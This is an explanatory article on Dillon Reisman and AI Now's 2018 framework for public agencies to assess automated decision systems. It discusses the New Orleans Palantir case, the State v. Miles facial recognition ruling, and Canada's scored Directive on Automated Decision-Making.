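# Dillon Reisman and AI Now's 2018 Algorithmic Impact Assessment framework for public agencies

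## Dillon Reisman, AI Now and the older assessments behind the report

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of how an automated decision system may affect people. Ideally, an agency completes it before it starts using the system. An automated decision system is software, together with the data and people around it, that makes or informs decisions. In April 2018, Reisman, Schultz and two colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, proposed in their report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that public agencies assess such systems in public before acquiring them.

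American governments already used many of these systems. Courts had software that scored how likely a defendant was to reoffend, police departments had programs that forecast where crime would occur, and school districts used statistical models to rate teachers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool helped officials judge a child's risk of abuse or neglect. Reisman, Whittaker and Crawford used this example in an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

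Reisman and colleagues complained in 2018 that hardly anyone had a list of the algorithmic systems public agencies used. Few agencies had an explicit duty to disclose what they used or planned to use, so the public depended on journalists, researchers and public records requests. Governments, they argued, lacked this information too. Their most telling evidence is a University of Maryland project in which a media law class sent records requests about criminal risk assessment algorithms to all fifty states. The replies varied so much that the class struggled to compare jurisdictions, and some students had to explain to the officials handling the requests what a criminal justice algorithm was. This was one class asking about one kind of software, but an agency that cannot recognise its own system when asked about it is poorly placed to judge whether the system is fair.

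The data analysis company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After a journalist revealed the partnership in February 2018, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues thought an assessment might have led the city to reject the system outright. Nobody can test that, but the case shows why they wanted assessments to cover every system, however an agency acquired it. Seattle's police had acquired a drone through a federal grant, and the New York and Los Angeles departments had bought surveillance equipment with money from private police foundations.

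### Reisman's career

Dillon Reisman, the report's first author, came to the subject through web privacy. He studied computer science at Princeton and wrote his senior thesis on how much a spy could learn by watching internet traffic. In *Cookies that give you away*, Reisman (2014) studied third-party cookies, the identifiers that advertising and analytics companies place in a browser through the pages it visits. If a person visits one page with tracker X and another with tracker Y, and their internet address changes in between, an eavesdropper cannot tell that the same person visited both. Once that person opens a third page carrying both trackers, the eavesdropper can link the visits. Reisman and his collaborators simulated 65 users browsing over three months and found that an eavesdropper could link 90% of a user's page visits, excluding the minority of pages with no identifying cookies.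 With only a quarter of the trackers in place, the method still linked about half. In a fuller draft that December, Englehardt, Reisman and colleagues (2014) estimated that an eavesdropper could reconstruct 62–73% of a typical user's browsing history.

Reisman then worked on Google's privacy team, where he advised product teams and built infrastructure to protect user data, according to his biography at Lawfare. He later returned to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy as a research engineer and studied A/B testing, the practice of showing different visitors different versions of a page to see which works better. His *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* draws on a January 2016 crawl of the 100,000 most popular websites. He found 3,306 that used one testing service, Optimizely, and about 51,471 experiments running on them. Some changed the political slant of a news headline.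 He could see the experiments only because Optimizely happened to leave its clients' settings readable in the page code, and he argued that transparency on the web should not depend on one company's engineering decision. The 2018 report calls for similar transparency from governments.

Reisman was a Technology Fellow at AI Now when the report came out. He then took a law degree at New York University and in 2021 joined the ACLU of New Jersey on a fellowship to study how the state's automated decision systems affect residents' rights. *Automated Injustice*, the organisation's investigation of such systems, covers facial recognition, Medicaid budgeting, pretrial risk scores and domestic violence risk assessments. The organisation has called for bans on some of these, going further than the 2018 report did.

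His most prominent case so far is *State v. Miles*. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021, a confidential informant who had not seen the killing gave police the nickname and Instagram username of a man in nearby camera footage. An officer ran the man's profile picture through a facial recognition system. One search returned ten candidates, with Tybear Miles in eighth place. Another returned images of Miles in the first five places. No witness identified him as the shooter. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over thirteen items about the technology, including its source code. The judge copied the list from a 2023 appeals court decision, *Arteaga*.

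Reisman argued before the New Jersey Supreme Court in March 2026 on behalf of the ACLU, the Innocence Project and others. The court ruled unanimously on 24 June 2026. Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, rejected the idea of a fixed checklist but held that prosecutors must disclose two kinds of information:

- what the police used, such as the software's name, maker and version, documentation of its error rates, and details of the database and the operator
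- how they used it, including the photograph they submitted, any edited copies, and the photographs that came back as matches.

He wrote that a fair trial will require at least this much in most cases. The court reversed the order on source code, but Miles may ask again if he can show a particular need for it.

Reisman called the decision "a really big win" against secret police technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology* (2026). The state attorney general's office also welcomed it because it confirmed that defendants have no automatic right to burdensome proprietary information. Reisman told reporters that he still did not know which government agency was responsible for the system, the same complaint made in 2018. The New Jersey State Police had searched their own records and found no request connected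 with the murder case.

The ruling gives a defendant information after the police have used a system on him. The 2018 report focused on the period before an agency has the system, and New Jersey had made little progress there. In November 2026, the sponsors of bills on police use of AI still wanted to learn how officers used the technology before choosing safeguards, according to Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*.

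### From a call for abolition to a procedure

AI Now had begun with a blunter demand. The first recommendation in its *AI Now 2017 Report*, published in October 2017, was that core public agencies should stop using "black box" systems, meaning systems closed to outside scrutiny. It named criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, and it covered software that agencies wrote themselves or licensed. The institute argued that the public should at least be able to audit, test and review such systems.

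Kate Crawford, AI Now's co-founder, said at the time that algorithmic decisions deserved the same due process protections as human ones. She added that an agency could sometimes disclose how a system performs without revealing its code, according to AI Now Institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*. The *Miles* court made roughly the same distinction nine years later, though the similarity doesn't prove influence.

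The 2017 recommendation left open what an agency would have to do for its system to stop counting as a black box. AI Now first sketched an answer, the algorithmic impact assessment, in a post in early 2018. The news site Inverse seems to have been describing that post when it quoted a sentence saying disclosure would show where "accountability research" should focus. In the April text, the same sentence reads "accountability research and community advocacy". If the quotation does come from the post, somebody widened the intended audience before the April version.

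New York City had decided in December 2017 to set up a task force on its own algorithms, and AI Now had lobbied it for stronger rules, as Apolitical's *New York writes new rules to rein in government by algorithm* recounted. The 2018 report uses the city's procedure as its model of agency purchasing.

AI Now published the report on 9 April 2018, and the ACLU article followed a day later. Two of Reisman's three co-authors, Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, had co-founded the institute. Crawford also worked at Microsoft Research, and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research group. The third, Jason Schultz, had written with Crawford in 2014 about due process and the privacy harms of prediction. Reisman and colleagues thanked Amanda Levendowski and Rashida Richardson for help with drafting and editing, and 26 other people by name for comments. Several of the 26 had written work the report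 cites: Danielle Citron on "technological due process", Michael Veale on the limits of a right to explanation, Nicole Ozer on Santa Clara County's surveillance law, and Andrew Selbst, who had already proposed something very similar for the police. Ed Felten, a co-author of the cookie study, was also among the 26. The report is best read as a consolidation of ideas this group had been developing for some years.

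### The models

An impact assessment may provide less accountability than its name suggests. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* compares impact assessments for the environment, human rights and privacy, and breaks them down into ten components, including public access, public consultation and redress. It finds that the degree of accountability varies widely, depending on choices people made as each scheme developed. So for each model that Reisman and colleagues named, it matters who sees the result and who can contest it.

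They drew most on environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US federal agencies must evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and publish an environmental impact statement. Outside experts and the public can comment. Reisman and colleagues credited the process with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, though they conceded that it had not solved environmental degradation. They supported the first claim with a 2008 law review article reporting that many people inside and outside the agencies believe it, which is evidence of the process's good reputation more than of its effect.

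The report also describes an environmental assessment for a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, that did not anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. According to the report, the residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement from the Federal Highway Administration. They had a means of contesting the assessment, but officials had completed it without noticing the harm that mattered most to the people living there. The report recommends hearing from such people early through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes its plan and invites responses before deciding.

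Reisman and colleagues drew other parts of their framework from two local surveillance laws. Seattle requires city agencies that acquire surveillance tools to disclose them publicly and report on their proposed use. As of mid-March 2018 the agencies had not begun the reports on technology they already had, but the city had started to publish a plain list of it, which Reisman and colleagues thought was a major asset for researchers on its own. They described no way for a resident to contest a Seattle report. A 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, goes further by requiring the elected Board of Supervisors to explicitly approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it. Reisman and colleagues cited that law to support their most ambitious claim, that the public can prevent the use of a system that fails to benefit the communities it affects. In Santa Clara, though, only elected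 officials can refuse a system, while the 2018 framework would let members of the public take their objections to an oversight body or a court.

The report discusses privacy and human rights assessments in much less detail. A privacy impact assessment is an organisation's study of what a planned system will do with personal information. A human rights assessment is a study, usually by a company, of how its activities may harm people's rights. Reisman and colleagues wrote that their framework draws directly on both, and for human rights they cited the United Nations' 2011 principles for business. They did not explain who sees either kind of assessment or who may challenge it, and it is hard to identify any feature of the framework that comes from these two alone.

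The closest forerunner to AI Now's framework was Selbst's (2017) proposal for "algorithmic impact statements" in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*. It was narrower, covering only predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. Police departments would have to consider the discriminatory effects of the technologies available to them, and the public could respond through notice and comment. Selbst acknowledged that a procedural rule would not necessarily restrain a department determined to discriminate, but he defended it as a first step, a way to find out how large the problem was before deciding on anything stronger.

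FAT/ML, a group of researchers working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, had already published principles for accountable algorithms and a "social impact statement". Reisman and colleagues pointed agencies to it for questions to ask about their own systems. Reisman told Apolitical that the AI Now proposal was one of the first to address algorithmic accountability outside academia. Seattle and Santa Clara County had acted earlier, but only on surveillance. AI Now broadened the scope to all of an agency's automated decisions, from teacher ratings to bail.

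Of the older models, Reisman and colleagues criticised data protection law most directly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. If the organisation finds that the risk is high, it must consult its national data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues thought the regulation's definition of automated profiling was a reasonable starting point for some agencies, but noted that it covers the evaluation of individuals and so can miss policing software that scores neighbourhoods. Their larger objection was that the process involves only the organisation and its regulator. As they described it, the organisation does not share its assessment with the public, outside researchers have no built-in right to review the system, and the people it evaluates gain no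 individual means of challenge.

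## What the report asked public agencies to do

Reisman and colleagues designed their framework to fill gaps they found in European data protection law, and gave it four goals. The public should know which automated decision systems significantly affect people's lives. Agencies should become expert enough to judge the systems they build or buy. Outside researchers should be able to examine those systems for as long as agencies use them. The public should also have a real opportunity to respond to a system and, if necessary, dispute its use.

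Reisman stressed the first and last of these when he explained the proposal in 2018. He told Apolitical that people should get notice when an algorithmic system makes a major decision about them, and should be able to respond and contest its use, which he said could be called "fundamental justice". In their ACLU article, Reisman, Whittaker and Crawford argued that because these systems affect the most vulnerable people, communities need far more control over which ones governments use.

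### Before the contract

The process starts before an agency commits to a system, so the agency can still negotiate over a problem or walk away. The public and elected officials can also object before the system harms anyone. Reisman and colleagues advised agencies to build the assessment into their existing purchasing routine. In New York City, an agency plans a purchase, publishes a solicitation, holds a competition, and selects and vets a vendor. It then negotiates a contract, which several oversight agencies must approve, and the city comptroller registers it. Under the framework, the agency does the assessment before it signs the contract. Donated systems may skip the purchasing routine, so for those the deadline is deployment.

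At this stage the agency makes four disclosures:

1. its own definition of "automated decision system"
2. a list of the systems it has or plans to acquire, with each one's purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable
3. a self-assessment of each system's possible inaccuracy, bias and harm, and of what the agency will do about them
4. a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.

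The agency may publish these together or one at a time, but must keep to this order. The public then comments on the whole package or on each part in turn. Reisman and colleagues saw some advantage in dealing with the definition and the list first, so that later rounds could focus on new evidence about particular systems. They did not suggest how long a comment period should last.

### What counts as a system

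The definition of an automated decision system determines which systems the public hears about. Reisman and colleagues warned against making it too broad, giving the example of a public servant who runs a spell-checker on her notes from an important meeting. The spell-checker is automated, but her agency should not have to assess it. A definition that is too narrow could leave out software that assigns children to schools or allocates housing.

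The report offered sample definitions of the systems to be covered, rather than one definition for every agency. An education department might cover the "systems, tools, or statistical models" that evaluate an individual teacher's performance. A criminal justice agency might use similar words for tools that evaluate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

Like the European definition of profiling, both sample definitions concern individuals, so they would not cover policing software that scores neighbourhoods. Such software can lead to heavier policing in some communities than in others, so Reisman and colleagues suggested including tools that "attempt to predict crime trends and recommend the allocation of policing resources".

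*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* also asked agencies to define "system" as more than software. Bias can come from the training data, or from how a judge or police officer fills in a risk assessment and interprets the score, and an agency that checks only the formula would miss it.

An agency that writes its own definition of "automated decision system" has an incentive to keep it narrow. To counter this, Reisman and colleagues proposed requiring every agency to publish its definition at least once, even if it believed it had no such systems, so that the public could judge whether the definition was reasonable. Agencies could also adopt a definition that had already survived a court challenge.

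### The agency's self-assessment

Reisman told Apolitical that public servants "are in many ways the experts on their own processes", and that much of the proposal was about keeping them aware of what their systems actually do. For the self-assessment, the agency should decide in advance which harms to look for. It should write up the results in enough detail for outside experts to scrutinise them, with a plain summary for everyone else. Before the formal comment period opens, it should also approach the communities the system will affect.

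The agency must then explain why the system will have a net positive impact on those communities, given the communities' own goals. Showing only that the software is accurate or saves staff time is not enough.

Reisman and colleagues warned that assessments of social harm often reflect the dominant culture and miss or misread the effects on marginalised groups. They asked agencies to consider two kinds of harm. A harm of allocation denies a group some resource or opportunity, as when lenders refuse mortgages to everyone in a particular zip code. A harm of representation reinforces a group's subordination, as when Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas". Most research on biased algorithms had focused on harms of allocation. Both examples come from private business, and Reisman and colleagues did not explain how an agency might measure a harm of representation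 in a system such as welfare.

The self-assessment would also help with records requests. Journalists and researchers who knew which systems an agency had could ask for specific records, and the staff handling the requests would know what to look for.

Under the framework, agencies first assess their own automated decision systems. Reisman and his co-authors were more cautious about who should advise on rules for all of New York City. In the NYCLU's *Letter to Mayor de Blasio*, they and other signatories asked the city to include community organisations on its task force and require appointees to disclose any funding from vendors. They also recommended leaving out the police department and two other agencies, because litigation or public criticism over such systems might give those agencies a conflict of interest.

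### What outside researchers would see

Reisman and colleagues thought that explaining an automated decision to the person it affects could be useful, but that many systems also need to be studied at the level of a group or a whole community. Their example was New York's "stop and frisk" policy, under which police stopped and searched people on the street. An explanation of one stop would not have revealed that over 80% of those stopped were Black or Latino men.

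Individuals can rarely do this kind of analysis themselves, so the framework gives outside researchers and auditors continuing access to the system. Reisman and colleagues suggested that this access begin within, for example, six months of deployment, by which time the system could already have done harm. If the self-assessment looked inadequate, researchers could use the comment period to ask for a review before deployment, but the framework does not oblige the agency to agree.

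Reisman and colleagues thought researchers could study many systems without the source code, using the inputs, the outputs and some simple information about the algorithm. They expected that agencies would often also have to provide training data or a record of past decisions. Researchers can use a record of past decisions to compare how a system treats different groups.

The agency would keep a public log of who had access and why. The researchers would have to publish their findings openly, after a delay if necessary. Affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted and help choose the research questions.

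Reisman, Whittaker and Crawford wanted people from many disciplines to take part. They pointed to the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, where different researchers had studied how the tool makes predictions, how staff use them and how it affects families. A later audit of that tool, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), used data the county had provided and found that the tool could label households with disabled residents as higher risk than other households. The ACLU of Florida said a different design might have discriminated less without meaningfully changing accuracy. The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. Under the AI Now framework, residents could have raised the findings when the county renewed its assessment and challenged the county if it still ignored them.

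### Trade secrets and money

Vendors often treat information about their products as a trade secret. Reisman and colleagues accepted that some core parts of a system have commercial value, but doubted that the same is true of the system's existence, the agency's purpose in acquiring it, or the results of the self-assessment. They wanted agencies to settle this before signing, while the vendor still wants the contract. At a minimum, the vendor would have to waive secrecy for information related to accountability, such as tests of how well the system performs and whether it affects some groups worse than others. They thought an agency should take a vendor's objection to meaningful outside review as a sign that the product conflicted with public accountability.

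Reisman and colleagues also hoped for a "race to the top", in which open vendors would win business from secretive ones, but they gave no example. In comments to New York's task force, the AI Now Institute (2019) complained that many vendors were obstructing scrutiny with broad proprietary claims, often without evidence that an inspection or audit posed any competitive risk.

The framework would also need money. Reisman and colleagues worried that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities that help them. In-house auditors might be paid, but they could come to share the interests of the agency they were checking. One proposal was for legislation to fund an independent, government-wide oversight body, similar to an inspector general's office, that would support research and community engagement. Lawmakers could also set aside money to pay external auditors,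 and support community boards that would review research proposals. Reisman and colleagues did not estimate the costs, and the ACLU article leaves funding as a question for lawmakers.

### Challenge and renewal

Reisman and colleagues added the due process challenge because they feared that agencies would treat the assessment as a formality if the public could only comment and the agency still made the final decision. The public could challenge an agency that broke the rules, for instance by failing to disclose a system or by accepting an overbroad claim of trade secrecy. People could also challenge a self-assessment that had missed a serious concern or failed to address it. If the agency refused to fix the problem after the comment period, the challengers could go to an oversight body or directly to court.

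The power to stop a system that fails to benefit the communities it affects is the strongest part of the proposal but the least developed. Reisman and colleagues did not specify who could bring a case, how long they would have, or how a court should decide whether a system benefits a community. The ACLU article contains a more cautious version, in which the public could "in some cases" challenge the adoption of a system and should have "some method of recourse" if an agency leaves harms unaddressed.

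The challenge is also to the system and its assessment. A defendant with a wrong risk score could argue that the court had assessed the software badly, but might have no new way to correct the score. Reisman and colleagues suggested only that an agency might explain, "if appropriate", how people can appeal individual decisions.

Agencies would have to renew their assessments regularly, for example every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. A minimal update would be enough if there had been no significant change in the system, the setting in which the agency uses it, or the need for outside research.

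### Palantir in New Orleans

The Palantir software that New Orleans police received for free is Reisman and colleagues' main example of a system that needed an assessment. Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed the agreement on 23 February 2012. His office later said the city council did not have to approve it because no money changed hands, according to Government Technology's *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*. Type Investigations (2018), which exposed the arrangement, reported that the council's president had never heard of it. Two University of Cincinnati professors who had evaluated the city's anti-violence strategy had not heard of it either, even though the software used a gang database they had helped design.

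Under the framework, the police would first have had to define "automated decision system", and the city might have disputed that the software was one. Current and former officials denied having practised "predictive policing" and described the software mainly as a faster way to search separate police databases. They acknowledged that two analysts had used it to assess people's risk of committing or suffering gun violence, and one analyst's work produced a list of about 3,900 people. A definition based on profiling individuals would cover that list, but one limited to predictive policing, as the officials understood it, might not. If the police had left the software out, residents could hardly have challenged the omission, because they had never heard of it.

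If the police had listed the software, they would have had to describe its purpose and reach. According to Type Investigations, its data included ballistics records, jail phone calls, social media posts and the cards on which officers recorded encounters with people, including those they did not arrest. The police denied using the software to search social media accounts. Officers had filled in more than 70,000 of these cards in 2011 and 2012. In a careful self-assessment, the police would have examined whom they were stopping, because people they stop often will have more recorded connections to others, including shooters and victims.

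It would also have had to show that the people on the list stood to benefit. Type Investigations reported that the police used the list to help choose people for "call-in" meetings, where officials offered job training and other help but threatened to prosecute any new crime to the fullest extent. One of the analysts said that little was done with the risk assessments. Of the 308 people who attended call-ins between October 2012 and March 2017, seven completed vocational training and 32 found work through a referral, while the authorities detained 50 after their call-in. Earlier counts could have informed the renewals in 2014 and 2016, although these figures could not have been available in 2012.

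In May 2016 one of the analysts told Palantir that he had made a "gang-member scorecard", which ranked people by the number and severity of gun-related events associated with them. A Palantir engineer replied that he had "serious concerns" about scoring people this way, because an opaque score could replace human judgement with a "veneer of quantitative certainty". Under the framework, a new ranking like this should have counted as a significant change and required a full new assessment. The analyst had made the scorecard in Excel, so an assessment of Palantir's product alone would have missed it.

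Outside researchers might not have been able to see the scorecard either. The city refused reporters' requests for it, citing public records exemptions for "security procedures" and "investigative techniques". Reisman and colleagues had proposed a way around vendors' trade secrets, but did not address confidentiality claimed by the police.

*Months after end of 'predictive policing' contract* (The Lens, 2018) provides some evidence of how officials might have viewed the comment period. By August 2018 a council set up by the next mayor was planning a similar tool, this time to direct people at high risk of violence to social services. Andrew Papachristos, the criminologist who was to design it, suggested meeting residents first "rather than repeat Palantir". One council member replied that this sounded "VERY time intensive and painful", and the mayor's director of strategic initiatives doubted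 that they had the capacity to do it well. Most members were unpaid volunteers with full-time jobs. If consultation had been optional in 2012, the police might well have skipped it.

The software faced a legal challenge only after six years of use. Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted of racketeering and drug conspiracy, argued that prosecutors should have disclosed any relevant information about him from Palantir's system. The district attorney's office said the software had played no role in his case. Government Technology reported that a judge allowed him to add the argument to his pending motion for a new trial. A New Orleans judge later granted a request for subpoenas to the mayor and others.

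Later evidence is mixed on Reisman and colleagues' conjecture that an assessment might have led the city to reject the software. The agreement was due to expire six days before the investigation appeared. About two weeks after the investigation appeared, Landrieu's office announced that it would not renew the agreement, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). That suggests publicity mattered. In 2012, however, the decision belonged to the mayor who signed the agreement, and the council had no authority to approve police contracts. Even in 2018, the council's president said he was not necessarily opposed to using data to help people at risk.

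In December 2020 the council voted 6–1 to ban the police from using predictive policing software and three other surveillance technologies (Juhasz, 2020, *City Council Bans Police From Using Facial Recognition Technology*). According to Police1, the council kept the ban on predictive policing when it later allowed facial recognition again.

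## What Canada and other governments adopted

New York City was the first to test AI Now's idea. A task force the city had promised in December 2017 began work the following year, with Whittaker among its members. It was to recommend how the city should choose which automated decision systems to regulate, explain the systems' decisions to people, and respond to harm the systems caused. The city never gave the outside members a full list of the systems its agencies used, so they could offer only general advice.

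In November 2019 New York City's task force recommended creating a central office to guide agencies and giving the public more information. Mayor Bill de Blasio then created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. The city did not adopt AI Now's sequence of assessment, comment and challenge, and AI Now published a critical "shadow report" in December. A 2022 city law required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, which gave New Yorkers a version of the list AI Now had asked for in 2018.

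### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the federal government, made assessment compulsory in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive took effect in April 2019 and gave departments until April 2020 to comply. Before putting a system into use, a department must complete a scored online questionnaire and publish the results. The score determines what else the department has to do.

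In 2018, Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Treasury Board's staff, explained in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* why the government chose an electronic questionnaire over the "text-heavy approaches" of the past. If every department answered the same questions and published the answers, researchers and civil society groups could compare systems across government. Officials could see which answers had raised their score and how they might lower it. The government could also demand more of risky systems than of trivial ones.

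Corriveau had other reasons for wanting assessments. In a survey that May, only 28% of Canadians said they would accept the use of AI to implement policies such as who may immigrate, and he thought public assessments could build trust. He also noted that an assessment is evidence of due diligence and could limit the government's legal liability. That would protect the agency, whereas Reisman and colleagues had designed their process partly to expose agencies to more challenges.

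He called the scoring the project's greatest challenge. His team had developed two methods and thought neither was optimal. He proposed that researchers at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, try the questionnaire on real cases and help find a better scoring method.

An early version of the form had about 57 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. A later version had 85, and the current one has 106. Of these, 65 concern risk and 41 concern mitigation, or what the department is doing to reduce the risk.

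The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, sets out how a system is scored. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points, questions about the system's impact on people up to 52, and the single question about the type of decision up to 8. The mitigation answers add up to at most 77. A department takes 15% off its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

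A system with a raw score of 90 has 53% of 169 points, which puts it in Level III. The mitigation threshold is 61.6 points, so a department with 62 mitigation points can reduce the system's score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II. With 61 points, the system would stay in Level III.

The table below lists some of the duties at each level, from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

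| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must | The Treasury Board |

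In the example, the 62nd mitigation point removes the requirement that a person make the final decision. The department would also no longer need its deputy head's approval or have to publish a plain description of how the system works. It would still have to tell people that it uses the system. Other duties, such as testing for bias and telling people how to contest a decision, apply at every level.

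Two features of the scoring conflict with the purpose of an assessment. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that scored nothing for it could still earn 67 and qualify for the reduction. An official who does not know the answer to a question must also choose the option with the lowest score, which is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but keeps the risk score down for risk questions.

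### The evidence of influence

Corriveau wanted government institutions to become better at evaluating their own systems, and he wanted "public consultation and external review". Reisman and colleagues had asked for both in the 2018 report, though he did not cite them. His remaining goal, to recommend suitable governance for each system, led to the scoring and the levels, which have no counterpart in AI Now's framework.

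The Directive's wording is better evidence of borrowing. Its 2023 text covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" that a department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. AI Now's sample definition for education departments uses the same three terms in the plural. The close match makes borrowing plausible, though both texts may have drawn on a third. Even if Canadian officials copied the phrase, it concerns which systems the rules cover, not how the public takes part.

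AI Now's April 2018 report cannot have been the origin of the Canadian project, which was already under way. Officials began drafting a white paper on AI publicly in 2017. According to its version history, they removed a "risk test" appendix on 21 November 2017 because it belonged in a directive. The Government of Canada (2018) finished the draft in April 2018 and did not cite AI Now in the footnotes. Université Laval dates the first Canadian algorithmic impact assessment to March 2018, after AI Now had sketched its own in a post but before it published the full report. Canadian officials could have taken the name from the post, and the report could have influenced the Directive in the year before the Directive took effect.

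Later accounts do not establish whether Canada's version came from AI Now's framework. The Government of Canada's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019) credits "open engagement with academia, industry and other governments", a phrase too broad to show whether AI Now was involved. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a 2021 paper, cites Reisman and colleagues for the general idea and Canada for a "checklist-style version", without saying that one came from the other. A direct acknowledgement by a Canadian official would be much stronger evidence than any of this.

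The Canadian scheme lacks AI Now's due process challenge. The white paper acknowledged that no organisation had both a clear mandate and the capability to handle complaints about biased data or algorithmic design. It suggested an advisory board of experts or a permanent body with staff. The 2023 Directive mentions an advisory board only as one of the experts a department may consult for a review. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board decides the consequences.

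Karanicolas (2019), in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, called the transparency provisions "a game-changer" but wanted a formal way for individuals and communities to raise concerns about biased results. The Directive does require departments to tell people how to contest an individual decision. A Canadian whose application is rejected may therefore have a clearer way to get the decision corrected than AI Now proposed, but no equivalent way to challenge the department's assessment of its software.

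### How the Directive has worked

Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, saw signs of a compliance problem in February 2021, less than a year after the compliance deadline. That month The Globe and Mail reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI in a hiring campaign without completing an assessment. The case revealed a possible breach and a gap in the Directive's coverage, which was then limited to services for people outside government. It was debatable whether hiring was such a service.

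Officials considered the Directive's scope and the timing of publication, among other problems, in their third review, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The amended text of April 2023 has no exception for internal services. Before a system goes into production, departments must publish the final assessment and either the expert review or a plain summary of it. For systems at Level II or above, they must also study how the project affects people of different genders and other identities.

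Even after the amendments, the Directive applies only to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, whereas AI Now wanted agencies to disclose and assess the systems they already had. The government also made its scheduled reviews of the rules less frequent, changing the interval from six months in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) to two years in the 2023 text.

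By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials in charge. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, told her that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Departments did not have to work with his team, though he thought the results were more robust when they did. IT staff had often completed the early assessments, and he doubted that they had the background in law and human rights to do it well.

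Kaye also found a case where publication helped people outside government. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process, discovered that the immigration department had published a gender and age analysis with its assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. Lawyers had previously requested such documents with little success. This one helped them learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. As Reisman and colleagues had predicted, disclosure helped outsiders ask better questions. But the department had volunteered more than usual, and Tao still had no special procedure for challenging what he found.

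The fourth review produced proposals that come somewhat closer to AI Now's concerns. In November 2024 the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and when staff overrule a system, and correct the problems they find. Ways to contest a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Before launching a system, a department would send the Treasury Board's staff a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. Expert reviewers would examine both the assessment and the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's (2025) guide to peer review already describes this wider role, which includes checking the assessment's content and ethical reasoning.

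Consultation ran until 8 January 2025, and officials planned to publish the new text late that spring, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The rules in force by May 2026 include at least one of the proposed changes, a requirement that officials formally approve an assessment each time they review and update it. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that its answers describe the system it built. It must publish the final version in English and French, and revisit the assessment on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functions or scope change. AI Now had suggested similar periodic renewal, but with a new round of public comment and challenge each time.

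The most extensive evidence on what departments disclose comes from a separate AI register, which the government first released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, counting systems by user, developer and stage, and coding the descriptions for what departments wrote about data, uncertainty and the role of human judgement. One researcher did the first coding and all four settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not measure how often they agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations. Because the study relies on departments' own descriptions, it cannot show how well the systems work.

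The entries came from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, 44% were still in development and 39% were in production. Roughly a fifth used personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify the data. Das and colleagues found few completed algorithmic impact assessments. They also cited a separate register run at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment.

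Neither figure is a rate of non-compliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, only systems involved in administrative decisions have to comply. Many entries in the federal register are chatbots, translation tools and legal research services for staff. A department still developing a system may also not have reached the deadline for publishing its assessment. To measure compliance, someone would have to work out which systems the Directive covers and then look for an assessment of each.

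Some individual entries are more worrying than the totals. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers interpret its flags. They also could not find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa and permit applications, under that name. It may be listed under another, but an applicant who had heard of Chinook would not know where to look.

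### New York State, Washington and the European Union

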